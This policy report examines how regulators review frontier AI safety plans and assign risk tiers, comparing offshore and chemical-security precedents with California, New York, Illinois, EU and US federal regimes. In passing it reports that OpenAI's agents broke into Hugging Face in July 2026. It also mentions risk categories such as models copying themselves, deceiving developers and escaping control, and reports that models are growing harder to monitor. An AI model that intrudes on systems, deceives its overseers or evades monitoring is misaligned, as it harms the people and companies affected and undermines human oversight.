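# How Regulators Review Frontier AI Safety Plans Across Risk Tiers

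## What plan review is and why regulators sort plans into tiers

Plan review is a form of safety regulation in which the law makes a company write down how it will control the dangers of its own work, and a regulator then examines what the company wrote. The examination may end in approval, in a demand for changes, or in no decision at all. Offshore oil operators in Britain and Norway work under arrangements of this kind, and American sites holding dangerous chemicals did so for years. Lawmakers have begun to apply the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each such company writes a safety plan, an account of how it will identify, assess and control severe risks from its models. (Laws and companies have other names for the same document, such as "frontier AI framework" or "safety and security framework".)

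A regulator with many plans to read usually sorts companies, sites or models into risk tiers. The tier determines how much each one must file and how closely officials check it.

### Why the company writes the plan

The argument for requiring firms to write safety plans is that they know their own operations better than regulators do. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies committee report based on a study of how four countries regulate pipelines and offshore drilling, calls this a "special information advantage". A drilling platform can fail through a combination of small faults peculiar to that platform, which an official who has never worked there cannot list in advance. The people who run the platform may be able to. The law therefore requires them to look for their own hazards, choose controls, record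 those choices, and review the plan at intervals.

Before 2010, American offshore rules were mostly narrow technical requirements. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Investigators criticised the rules for treating each risk factor alone, as though the regulator could identify most dangers and prescribe a fix for each. About six months after the explosion, the government finalised a rule, first proposed in 2006, that requires every offshore operator to run its own safety management system. The government also kept the technical requirements, and such combinations are common.

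### Other ways to regulate the same danger

The committee sorted safety rules into four kinds, based on whether a rule requires an action or a result and whether it targets one cause of the danger or the danger as a whole.

| Kind of rule | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed technical rule (an action, one cause) | Install a particular type of valve | Misses hazards the regulator does not know about, and goes out of date |
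| Performance standard (a result, one cause) | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Needs a measurable result that really bears on the harm |
| Required plan (an action, the whole danger) | Analyse the risks, run a safety programme, revise it regularly | Hard to judge, and can turn into paperwork |
| General duty or liability (a result, the whole danger) | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards | Penalties mostly come after the harm, and firms may discount them |

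A fixed technical rule is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a required valve is installed. But someone in government has to know which valve is right and notice when a better one appears. A performance standard requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. This works for sulphur dioxide, which instruments can measure at the smokestack. It works much less well for a rare catastrophe, because the regulator has to choose an intermediate result as a proxy and may choose whatever is easiest to measure.

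Plan-based rules require a company to manage risk, but they don't require it to reach a particular level of safety. A company can write a good plan, follow it, comply fully with the law and still have a catastrophe. The committee thought it a mistake to call these rules "performance-based", as people often do, and the same mistake is easy to make with AI. A regulator can add performance standards for the plan to meet, as the American chemical programme did, but these are separate from the requirement to plan.

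Licensing does not appear in the table because the committee treated it as a way of enforcing any of the four kinds of rule. A regulator that licenses a product judges the finished product and decides whether to allow it on the market, whereas in plan review it judges how the company manages risk, which may cover products that do not exist yet. In practice, plan review can work like licensing. A British offshore operator must convince the Health and Safety Executive that its plan rests on rigorous analysis before work can begin, so acceptance of the plan functions much like a licence. American pipeline operators, by contrast, write their plans and keep them on file, and inspectors may read them once the programme is running. The British approach requires the regulator to have enough experts on staff to answer each applicant in reasonable time.

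In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning to propose something close to plan review for AI. They recommend that governments begin mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and move towards specific rules as knowledge accumulates. The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions, and they concede that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions fail. One assumption is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, which is the same information argument. Another is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so someone outside the company has to read the plan.

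Schuett and colleagues' argument depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This also looks like their least secure assumption, because they assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and judging a plan takes expertise too. They recognize this and urge governments to build regulatory capacity urgently, but until that happens, a regulator could approve plans it does not really understand.

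There is little evidence that requiring plans makes anything safer. The Transportation Research Board found one study that could support a causal claim, Lori Bennear's 2007 analysis of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants. Facilities in states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic emissions by about 30 percent compared with facilities elsewhere, but after six years they no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. An index from Norway's offshore regulator suggests that the likelihood of a major accident fell by about half in a decade, but major accidents are too rare to verify the figure, and it is unclear how much of any fall the planning rules caused. People in the offshore industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick safety documentation that has little relation to what workers do. Bennear's result is consistent with plans turning into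 that kind of paperwork over time, but it does not establish that closer review would have prevented this.

### Why regulators do not read every plan with the same care

Close reading is slow and needs people who are hard to hire. At the time of the committee's study, the American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They could make over 20,000 inspections a year because they worked from checklists and often visited several facilities in a day. The British and Norwegian regulators, which built their systems around plans, employed relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities, and British officials would spend days on a visit talking to workers and managers. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that auditing one operator's management systems could take nearly a year. The American pipeline regulator had trouble recruiting and keeping suitable people,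 partly because private companies paid more.

A regulator in this position has to ration its attention, and some do so without using the word "tier". American federal auditors used a 132-page manual to examine the safety programmes of interstate gas transmission pipelines. For local gas distribution systems, state inspectors used an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly yes-or-no. The rules for local systems were simpler, but the committee suspected that the form was also short because state inspectors' skills were uneven. The difference in scrutiny was greater in nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently posted at least two inspectors at each of about 100 nuclear power plants, but it delegated authority over nuclear materials to state agencies because there were some 20,000 licence holders and each posed a far smaller risk.

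The other reason for tiers is the cost of a plan to the company. A small firm may have to hire or train people to do risk analysis, or pay consultants. Small pipeline operators tended to prefer the fixed rules that their larger competitors complained about, because they at least knew what a fixed rule required. A lower tier with lighter paperwork reduces the burden on small firms.

This second reason can conflict with the first, because a small firm is not necessarily safe. The Transportation Research Board pointed out that even small gas utilities could have catastrophic accidents, since their pipes run close to where people live. If a regulator puts companies in a low tier because they are small, it may overlook some dangerous ones. Firms may also change their operations to evade a threshold. A 1998 study of chemical risk plans found that smaller firms were moving hazardous chemicals off-site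 to fall below the regulatory limit, and that some of those chemicals were then kept in unsafe conditions, increasing the risk the rule was meant to reduce.

### The American chemical security programme

The fullest precedent for formal tiers is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, which the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes the process. A site that held any of 322 listed chemicals above a threshold quantity had to report to the department, which decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the highest. In September 2016 there were 2,947 high-risk sites, out of hundreds of thousands of US sites that handled hazardous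 chemicals. Each had to submit one of three kinds of plan showing how it met whichever of 18 performance standards applied to it, on matters such as perimeter security, access control and cybersecurity. A standard plan set out measures the site had chosen itself. An industry-wide plan (officially an "Alternative Security Program") used a programme from a trade body, another third party or a government, provided the department found it equivalent. A template plan, open only to sites in tiers 3 and 4, followed a list of measures the department had already declared sufficient. Congress added the template route in December 2014, after complaints that plans were burdensome to write and that the department was slow to approve them. In 2015 GAO estimated that the roughly 900 plans still waiting could take another 9 to 12 months.

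The same 2014 act extended the programme for four years. The programme's legal authority appears to have lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it, and any later revival is unconfirmed. CFATS is therefore safer to use as a record of how tiered review worked than as an example of current law.

### What an AI developer puts in its plan

Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds such systems, though each law draws its own line around the term. The research organisation METR compared the published safety plans of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some companies have since revised theirs, so the counts below describe December 2025. The usual contents are these:

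- Risk categories, meaning the kinds of severe harm the company will watch for. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and AI that automates AI research at an expert's level. Some plans add models that copy themselves across servers, large-scale manipulation of people, or models that deceive their own developers.
- Capability thresholds, in nine plans. A threshold is a level of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections.
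- Evaluations, which are tests of how close a model has come to a threshold. Nine plans say when or how often the company will run them. Seven commit it to drawing out the model's full ability, so that a lazy test does not produce a reassuring score.
- Safeguards on use, in all twelve, such as limits on who gets access and measures that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests.
- Security for the model weights, in eleven. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls.
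- Conditions for stopping. Nine plans say when the company would halt deployment of a model, and eight say when it would halt development.

All twelve also provide for some form of oversight and for updating the plan itself.

These parts form a chain. OpenAI's plan, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not the company means to release it. If the evaluation understates what the model can do, none of the later steps happens. (These levels are the company's own classification of its models. A regulator's risk tier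 is a separate thing, even where the two use similar words.)

Under CFATS, the American government wrote the list of chemicals and the 18 standards, and a site only had to explain how it met them. Most AI developers, by contrast, choose their own risk categories and thresholds, and the choices vary a good deal. Cohere's plan covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, while Meta's concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. So an official reviewing an AI plan has to judge whether the company picked the right thresholds before judging whether it will respect them, and the first judgment is probably harder. Twelve plans is not many to read, so any shortage will be of people who can judge the thresholds.

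### What a tiered regime has to settle

Whatever the industry, a government that sorts plans into tiers has four questions to answer.

1. Who is in which tier? CFATS sorted individual sites by risk. An AI regulator could sort companies, or models, or both, and has to decide what counts as a risk driver, a fact that makes one of them more dangerous than another.
2. What do they file? The choice runs from a full plan written for the company's own circumstances down to a template or a short form.
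3. Who checks it? Under CFATS federal officials read the plans and inspected the sites. The American offshore regulator makes operators hire independent auditors, which saves staff but leaves it having to judge the auditors.
4. What makes the answer change? A company can grow more dangerous, or the regulator can change how it measures danger. The Department of Homeland Security revised its method of scoring risk in the autumn of 2016, and by the following April at least one site with an approved plan no longer counted as high-risk. A chemical site can at least weigh what is in its tanks. An AI developer has to test each new model to find out what it can do.

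## What regulators now do with frontier AI developers' safety plans

As of early December 2026, no law makes a frontier AI developer wait for a regulator to approve its safety plan. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write a plan, publish it and follow it. The European Union's regulator receives plans in full and can order changes afterwards. The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements, which focus more on testing models than on reading plans. Both the state laws and the European rules let a company set its own limits on acceptable risk, so officials' power to act on a plan with bad limits matters a lot, and state officials have very little.

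### California: the company publishes and the state reads incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws much like it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a safety plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the aim as covering the largest developers and the most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies.

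The plan must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk from models it uses internally. The company must review the plan at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, provided it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

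The company posts its plan on its own website, and the Act does not require it to send the plan to anyone. State officials read the same redacted copy as the public unless the Attorney General obtains the full version in an investigation.

The state does receive two other kinds of document. Both go to the Office of Emergency Services, which runs California's disaster response, through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. One is a report of a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. (If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.) The other is a summary of any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers send this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The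 Act requires the agency to review developers' incident reports and to guard the internal-risk summaries closely, but it doesn't require the agency to review the summaries.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act reserves that term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident without physical harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1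 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in to California only if the agents' conduct met the deception criterion.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though employees can sue under its whistleblower protections. A large developer is liable for the penalty if it fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own plan. Setting a threshold too high is not a violation. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Companies therefore have a reason to make fewer firm commitments, since they can be penalized for breaking them.

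Analysts disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, interpret it as trusting companies to choose their own practices and having government bodies verify their claims.

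The advocacy group's view fits the text of the Act better. The Act protects employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it gives no official an express power to inspect a company, test a model or order a change to a plan. Ziosi and colleagues themselves think California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so part of the verification they describe has yet to be built.

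There is a case for requiring only publication. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Before SB 53, a company could drop a voluntary commitment without legal consequence. Now a company that drops one must publish the change and give a reason, and until it does, the Attorney General can hold it to the old text.

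California added two auditing laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both began as bills about who may conduct audits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers or their models, giving certified developers some protection in court. The legislature amended both bills before passing them. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to undergo an audit, since Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of American requirements from late November 2026, mentions annual compliance audits only under Illinois law.

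### What California still has to decide

Ziosi and colleagues name three early choices that will shape how the law works: which companies it should cover, how detailed the plans should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

The thresholds for coverage are in the statute, so only the legislature can change them. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" companies. The revenue test can miss well-funded companies, because one that has raised billions from investors but sells very little can train a model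 above the compute threshold without needing a safety plan. The company would still have to report incidents and publish a short report on each model it releases, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but it would not have to summarise any risk assessment.

The level of detail is harder to settle because no agency has clear authority over it. The Act expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that could stand in for California's own. So the companies initially decide how much to write under each of the ten headings. An Attorney General who thinks a plan is too thin to count as a "compliant document" would have to sue to establish that. A court might then decide how much detail is enough, but only for that company's plan and probably long after the company published it.

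New legislation would be quicker. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) summarises them as safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Standards would give officials something to judge a plan against, which SB 53 does not. The legislature has not acted on the recommendations.

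Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Act defines these incidents narrowly, so this is a legal problem as well as a problem of sorting reports.

### New York: registration before operation

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amending bill, which replaced the original with something close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

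The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers the same two classes of company and the same ten subjects as California's law. It requires a plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. That difference may give New York's Attorney General a better argument against a vague plan, though nobody has tested it. New York also requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours of the developer concluding that an incident has happened or learning facts that make it reasonable to think so.

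The larger difference is that New York created an office for this work, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs.

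The statement must give only the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact with questions. None of this concerns safety, though the requirement sounds like a licence. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model is transferred or the information changes materially. The Act lets DIGIT prescribe the form and require further information. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, puts the penalty for failing to file, or for filing false information, at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for each later one.

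The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. DIGIT will also receive each quarter's summary of internal risk within 30 days of the quarter's end. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of its chosen schedule.

On the day the portal opened, New York Governor Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety plans, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a report in the trade publication The Paypers. This is the closest thing to plan review that any American state has announced.

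But the Act contains no procedure to follow after a bad review. DIGIT can ask the company's contacts questions and pass incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. From 2028 it will publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. It has no express power to reject a plan that covers the ten subjects or to make the company rewrite it.

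The office is also new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first appointment in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Charging developers for the office's costs should make it easier to pay for more staff, but it is unclear whether DIGIT can hire people who can tell a good threshold from a bad one.

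### Illinois: an outside auditor from 2028

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found its definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical to those in California and New York, except that Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them. Advocates had tried and failed to get this requirement into the two earlier laws. According to Tam, the audits are annual and begin in 2028.

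These compliance audits check whether a company does what its plan commits it to do. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped tests it had promised to run, or released a model without the safeguards its own thresholds called for. In California, somebody would have to leak that information. The audits do not establish whether the thresholds were sensible, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law bars Illinois cities and local governments from writing their own AI rules.

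The audit requirement has not deterred the industry. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the foundation for a de facto national standard.

### The European Union: a regulator that receives the full plan

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and imposes heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

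Safety plans like those American states prescribe come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Providers can follow the Code, a voluntary document of July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits each signatory to write a safety plan and to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the plan. The signatory also writes a report on each model that sets out the risk assessment and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must receive this report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has supplied an interim report and is acting in good faith. The chapter eases some of these requirements for smaller firms and for models similar to earlier ones. A provider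 that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The AI Office does not approve the plan or the report, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act when it thinks a plan is inadequate, though the model may already be on sale by then.

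A run of public safety incidents prompted the first known use of this position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. It asked how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Several of these questions concern the substance of a safety plan, but there is no sign yet that the AI Office routinely examines each plan and replies to it.

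Some campaigners doubt that the Commission could do that well at present. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They call on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A false figure for computing power could keep a model out of the systemic-risk class, and the AI Office might then never receive a plan for it.

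Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to write or file a safety plan. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot approve or block a release.

### Washington: voluntary tests and a voluntary accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios reported the outline, which the Croatian news site tportal relayed. Under that outline, a developer works with the government to determine whether a model falls within the framework. If it does, the government could have access to it for up to 30 days before public release to carry out security assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft.

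The White House shares its criteria for deciding which models are covered, and its method for assessing their cyber capabilities, only with developers and researchers who need them. One argument for keeping the tests secret is that a published method could show an attacker what the government considers dangerous. But keeping the criteria secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has left out a model that should be covered. Companies were also asking for clarity so that they could know in time whether a future model would fall under the rules. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions.

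On 29 September 2026, the White House and six companies signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and notes that the accord is legally unenforceable. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It resembles the Illinois law, but companies face no penalty for breaking it.

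Binding federal rules exist only as proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises one of them, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated among members of Congress. Covered developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain kinds of imminent risk. The department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The framework behind the bill would apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds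 $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would include rich companies with few sales, which SB 53 leaves out.

The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The federal government may also challenge state AI laws under an existing executive order, according to KPMG (2026). However, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a consensus is emerging in the states and abroad on requiring developers to implement and publish safety plans, and a possible federal bill is drawing on it.

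The midterm elections in November gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks that would be pretty hard without watering down the rules, so the state laws are likely to remain the only binding ones in the US for some time.

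### Approval and tiers in practice

| Regime | Who it covers | What happens to the safety plan | What officials can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The company posts it on its website | Read incident reports and internal-risk summaries; sue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The company posts it; DIGIT and a university centre intend to review it | Ask questions; sue |
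| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Nearly the same | The company posts it; an auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Signatories send the full text to the AI Office | Ask questions, test the model, order changes, remove it from the market, fine |
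| US voluntary framework | Developers who take part, if the model meets unpublished criteria | It involves access to the model, with no known filing of a plan | Test the model before release |
| White House accord | Six signatories | It has no known filing with the government | Nothing enforceable |

Under these regimes, no regulator approves a plan before a company trains a model, but some of the regimes impose duties that early. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run. New York also requires a disclosure statement on file before development begins, and the EU requires notice once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold. In each case officials may learn that a powerful model is coming, but they cannot decide whether the company is ready to build it.

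No AI regulator's approval is currently required before release either. California and New York let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to read it first. In the EU, the model report can also arrive that day, or later. Of these arrangements, only the federal framework is designed to give officials time with a model before the public has it. Officials examine the model rather than the plan, and because the framework is voluntary, they cannot use it to delay a release against the company's wishes. British offshore operators, by contrast, cannot start work until the regulator has accepted their plan.

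No regime has more than two tiers of duties in practice. In the American states, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents. A large one must also write a safety plan. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers whose models carry systemic risk also have safety duties. The Code allows lighter reporting for some signatories in this second group, but it doesn't create a formal third tier.

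These tiers also differ from those in the American chemical security programme, where even sites in the lowest tier had to submit a security plan. In AI, only developers in the top tier have to write a safety plan, and the tier doesn't affect how closely anyone reads it. With perhaps a dozen plans in existence, regulators have had little reason to sort them further. But the models covered by those plans vary greatly in how dangerous they are, and the state filings don't reflect this. If OpenAI releases one model that it rates "Critical" under its own plan and another that it rates below "High", it must give California the same kind of report on each, on the day of release.

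## Assigning a developer or model to a risk tier

Regulators assign tiers based on what they measure, so a danger they don't measure cannot raise anyone's tier. The American chemical programme, CFATS, measured physical substances and still left out much of the risk. AI regulators can use computing power or revenue, which are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. They can also use a model's capabilities and who has access to it, which are more closely related to danger but harder to establish.

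### How the chemical programme assigned tiers

The Department of Homeland Security worked through four steps.

1. Sites that held any of the 322 listed chemicals above its screening quantity reported their holdings through an online survey. About 40,000 sites reported.
2. Officials decided which of these sites were high-risk. By January 2013 they had picked out about 4,400, or 11 percent, and only those sites had to meet the security standards.
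3. Each high-risk site assessed its own vulnerability, describing the threats it faced, its weak points and the protections it already had.
4. The department calculated a risk score and used it to set the final tier. It had three scoring models, covering release of a chemical, theft or diversion, and sabotage, and the choice depended on the chemical.

By January 2013 about 3,500 sites had a final tier, roughly 90 percent of them because of the risk of theft or diversion. Most sites were in the lower tiers. GAO counted 2,496 in tiers 3 and 4 in April 2017. The total number of high-risk sites had been 2,947 the previous September, so tiers 1 and 2 together probably held fewer than 500.

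The risk score was supposed to combine three elements: consequence (the harm a successful attack would cause), threat (the likelihood that someone would attempt one) and vulnerability (the likelihood that the attempt would succeed). In 2013 GAO told Congress that the department was not fully using any of them. For consequence, it counted human casualties but not economic damage, although its own rule covered both. It ignored threat for the 90 percent of sites that were tiered for theft or diversion, and used outdated threat information for the rest. It also ignored vulnerability, scoring every site as equally easy to attack, whatever its location or defences. Officials had the sites' own vulnerability assessments but did not trust them enough to use them for tiering, and considered vulnerability later, when they reviewed the security plan.

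There is a case for leaving vulnerability out at this stage. If a strong fence moved a site into a lower tier, the regulator would check that site less closely, even though the fence is one of the things it should check. Leaving out threat and economic damage is harder to defend.

GAO recommended that the department include all three elements and then have independent experts review the result. The department agreed, but it did not revise its method until the autumn of 2016, nine years after the programme began. It then had to reassess existing sites using the new method.

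### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As compute and data have increased, models' general capability has tended to improve fairly regularly. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that developers can use this regularity to forecast a model's abilities before training begins. No other measure of the model itself is available that early.

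Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU chose compute as the test. One advantage is that the government can publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares this to American export controls, which set public limits on things like the length of encryption keys while officials kept their assessment methods classified, so exporters could work out their obligations without learning those methods. She wants the White House to publish a similar compute or capability screen for its voluntary testing framework.

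*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the main case against training-compute thresholds. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) It discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state's present law. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better when they have more computing power for reasoning after training, which a count of training operations leaves out.

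It is also hard to say what counts as training. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial text for it to learn from. The model exceeds California's threshold only if generating the text counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs that fail and restart, experimental techniques that turn out not to help, and models that continue learning after release. California's current law does include later fine-tuning in the total. Where the rules are unclear, a company has a reason to choose a counting method that keeps it just below the threshold.

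A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The drafters of SB 1047 tried to prevent this by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today, so a regulator using compute may not miss many of the largest. But a system of several tiers must also separate the dangerous models above the threshold from the merely large ones, and the regulator will have trouble doing that with compute.

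### Revenue, spending and valuation

Revenue indicates how much regulation a company can afford, and it is easy to verify from the company's accounts. The three state laws use it to spare smaller developers from writing safety plans. But revenue is only weakly related to danger, and a revenue threshold like the one in California's law misses well-funded companies with few sales.

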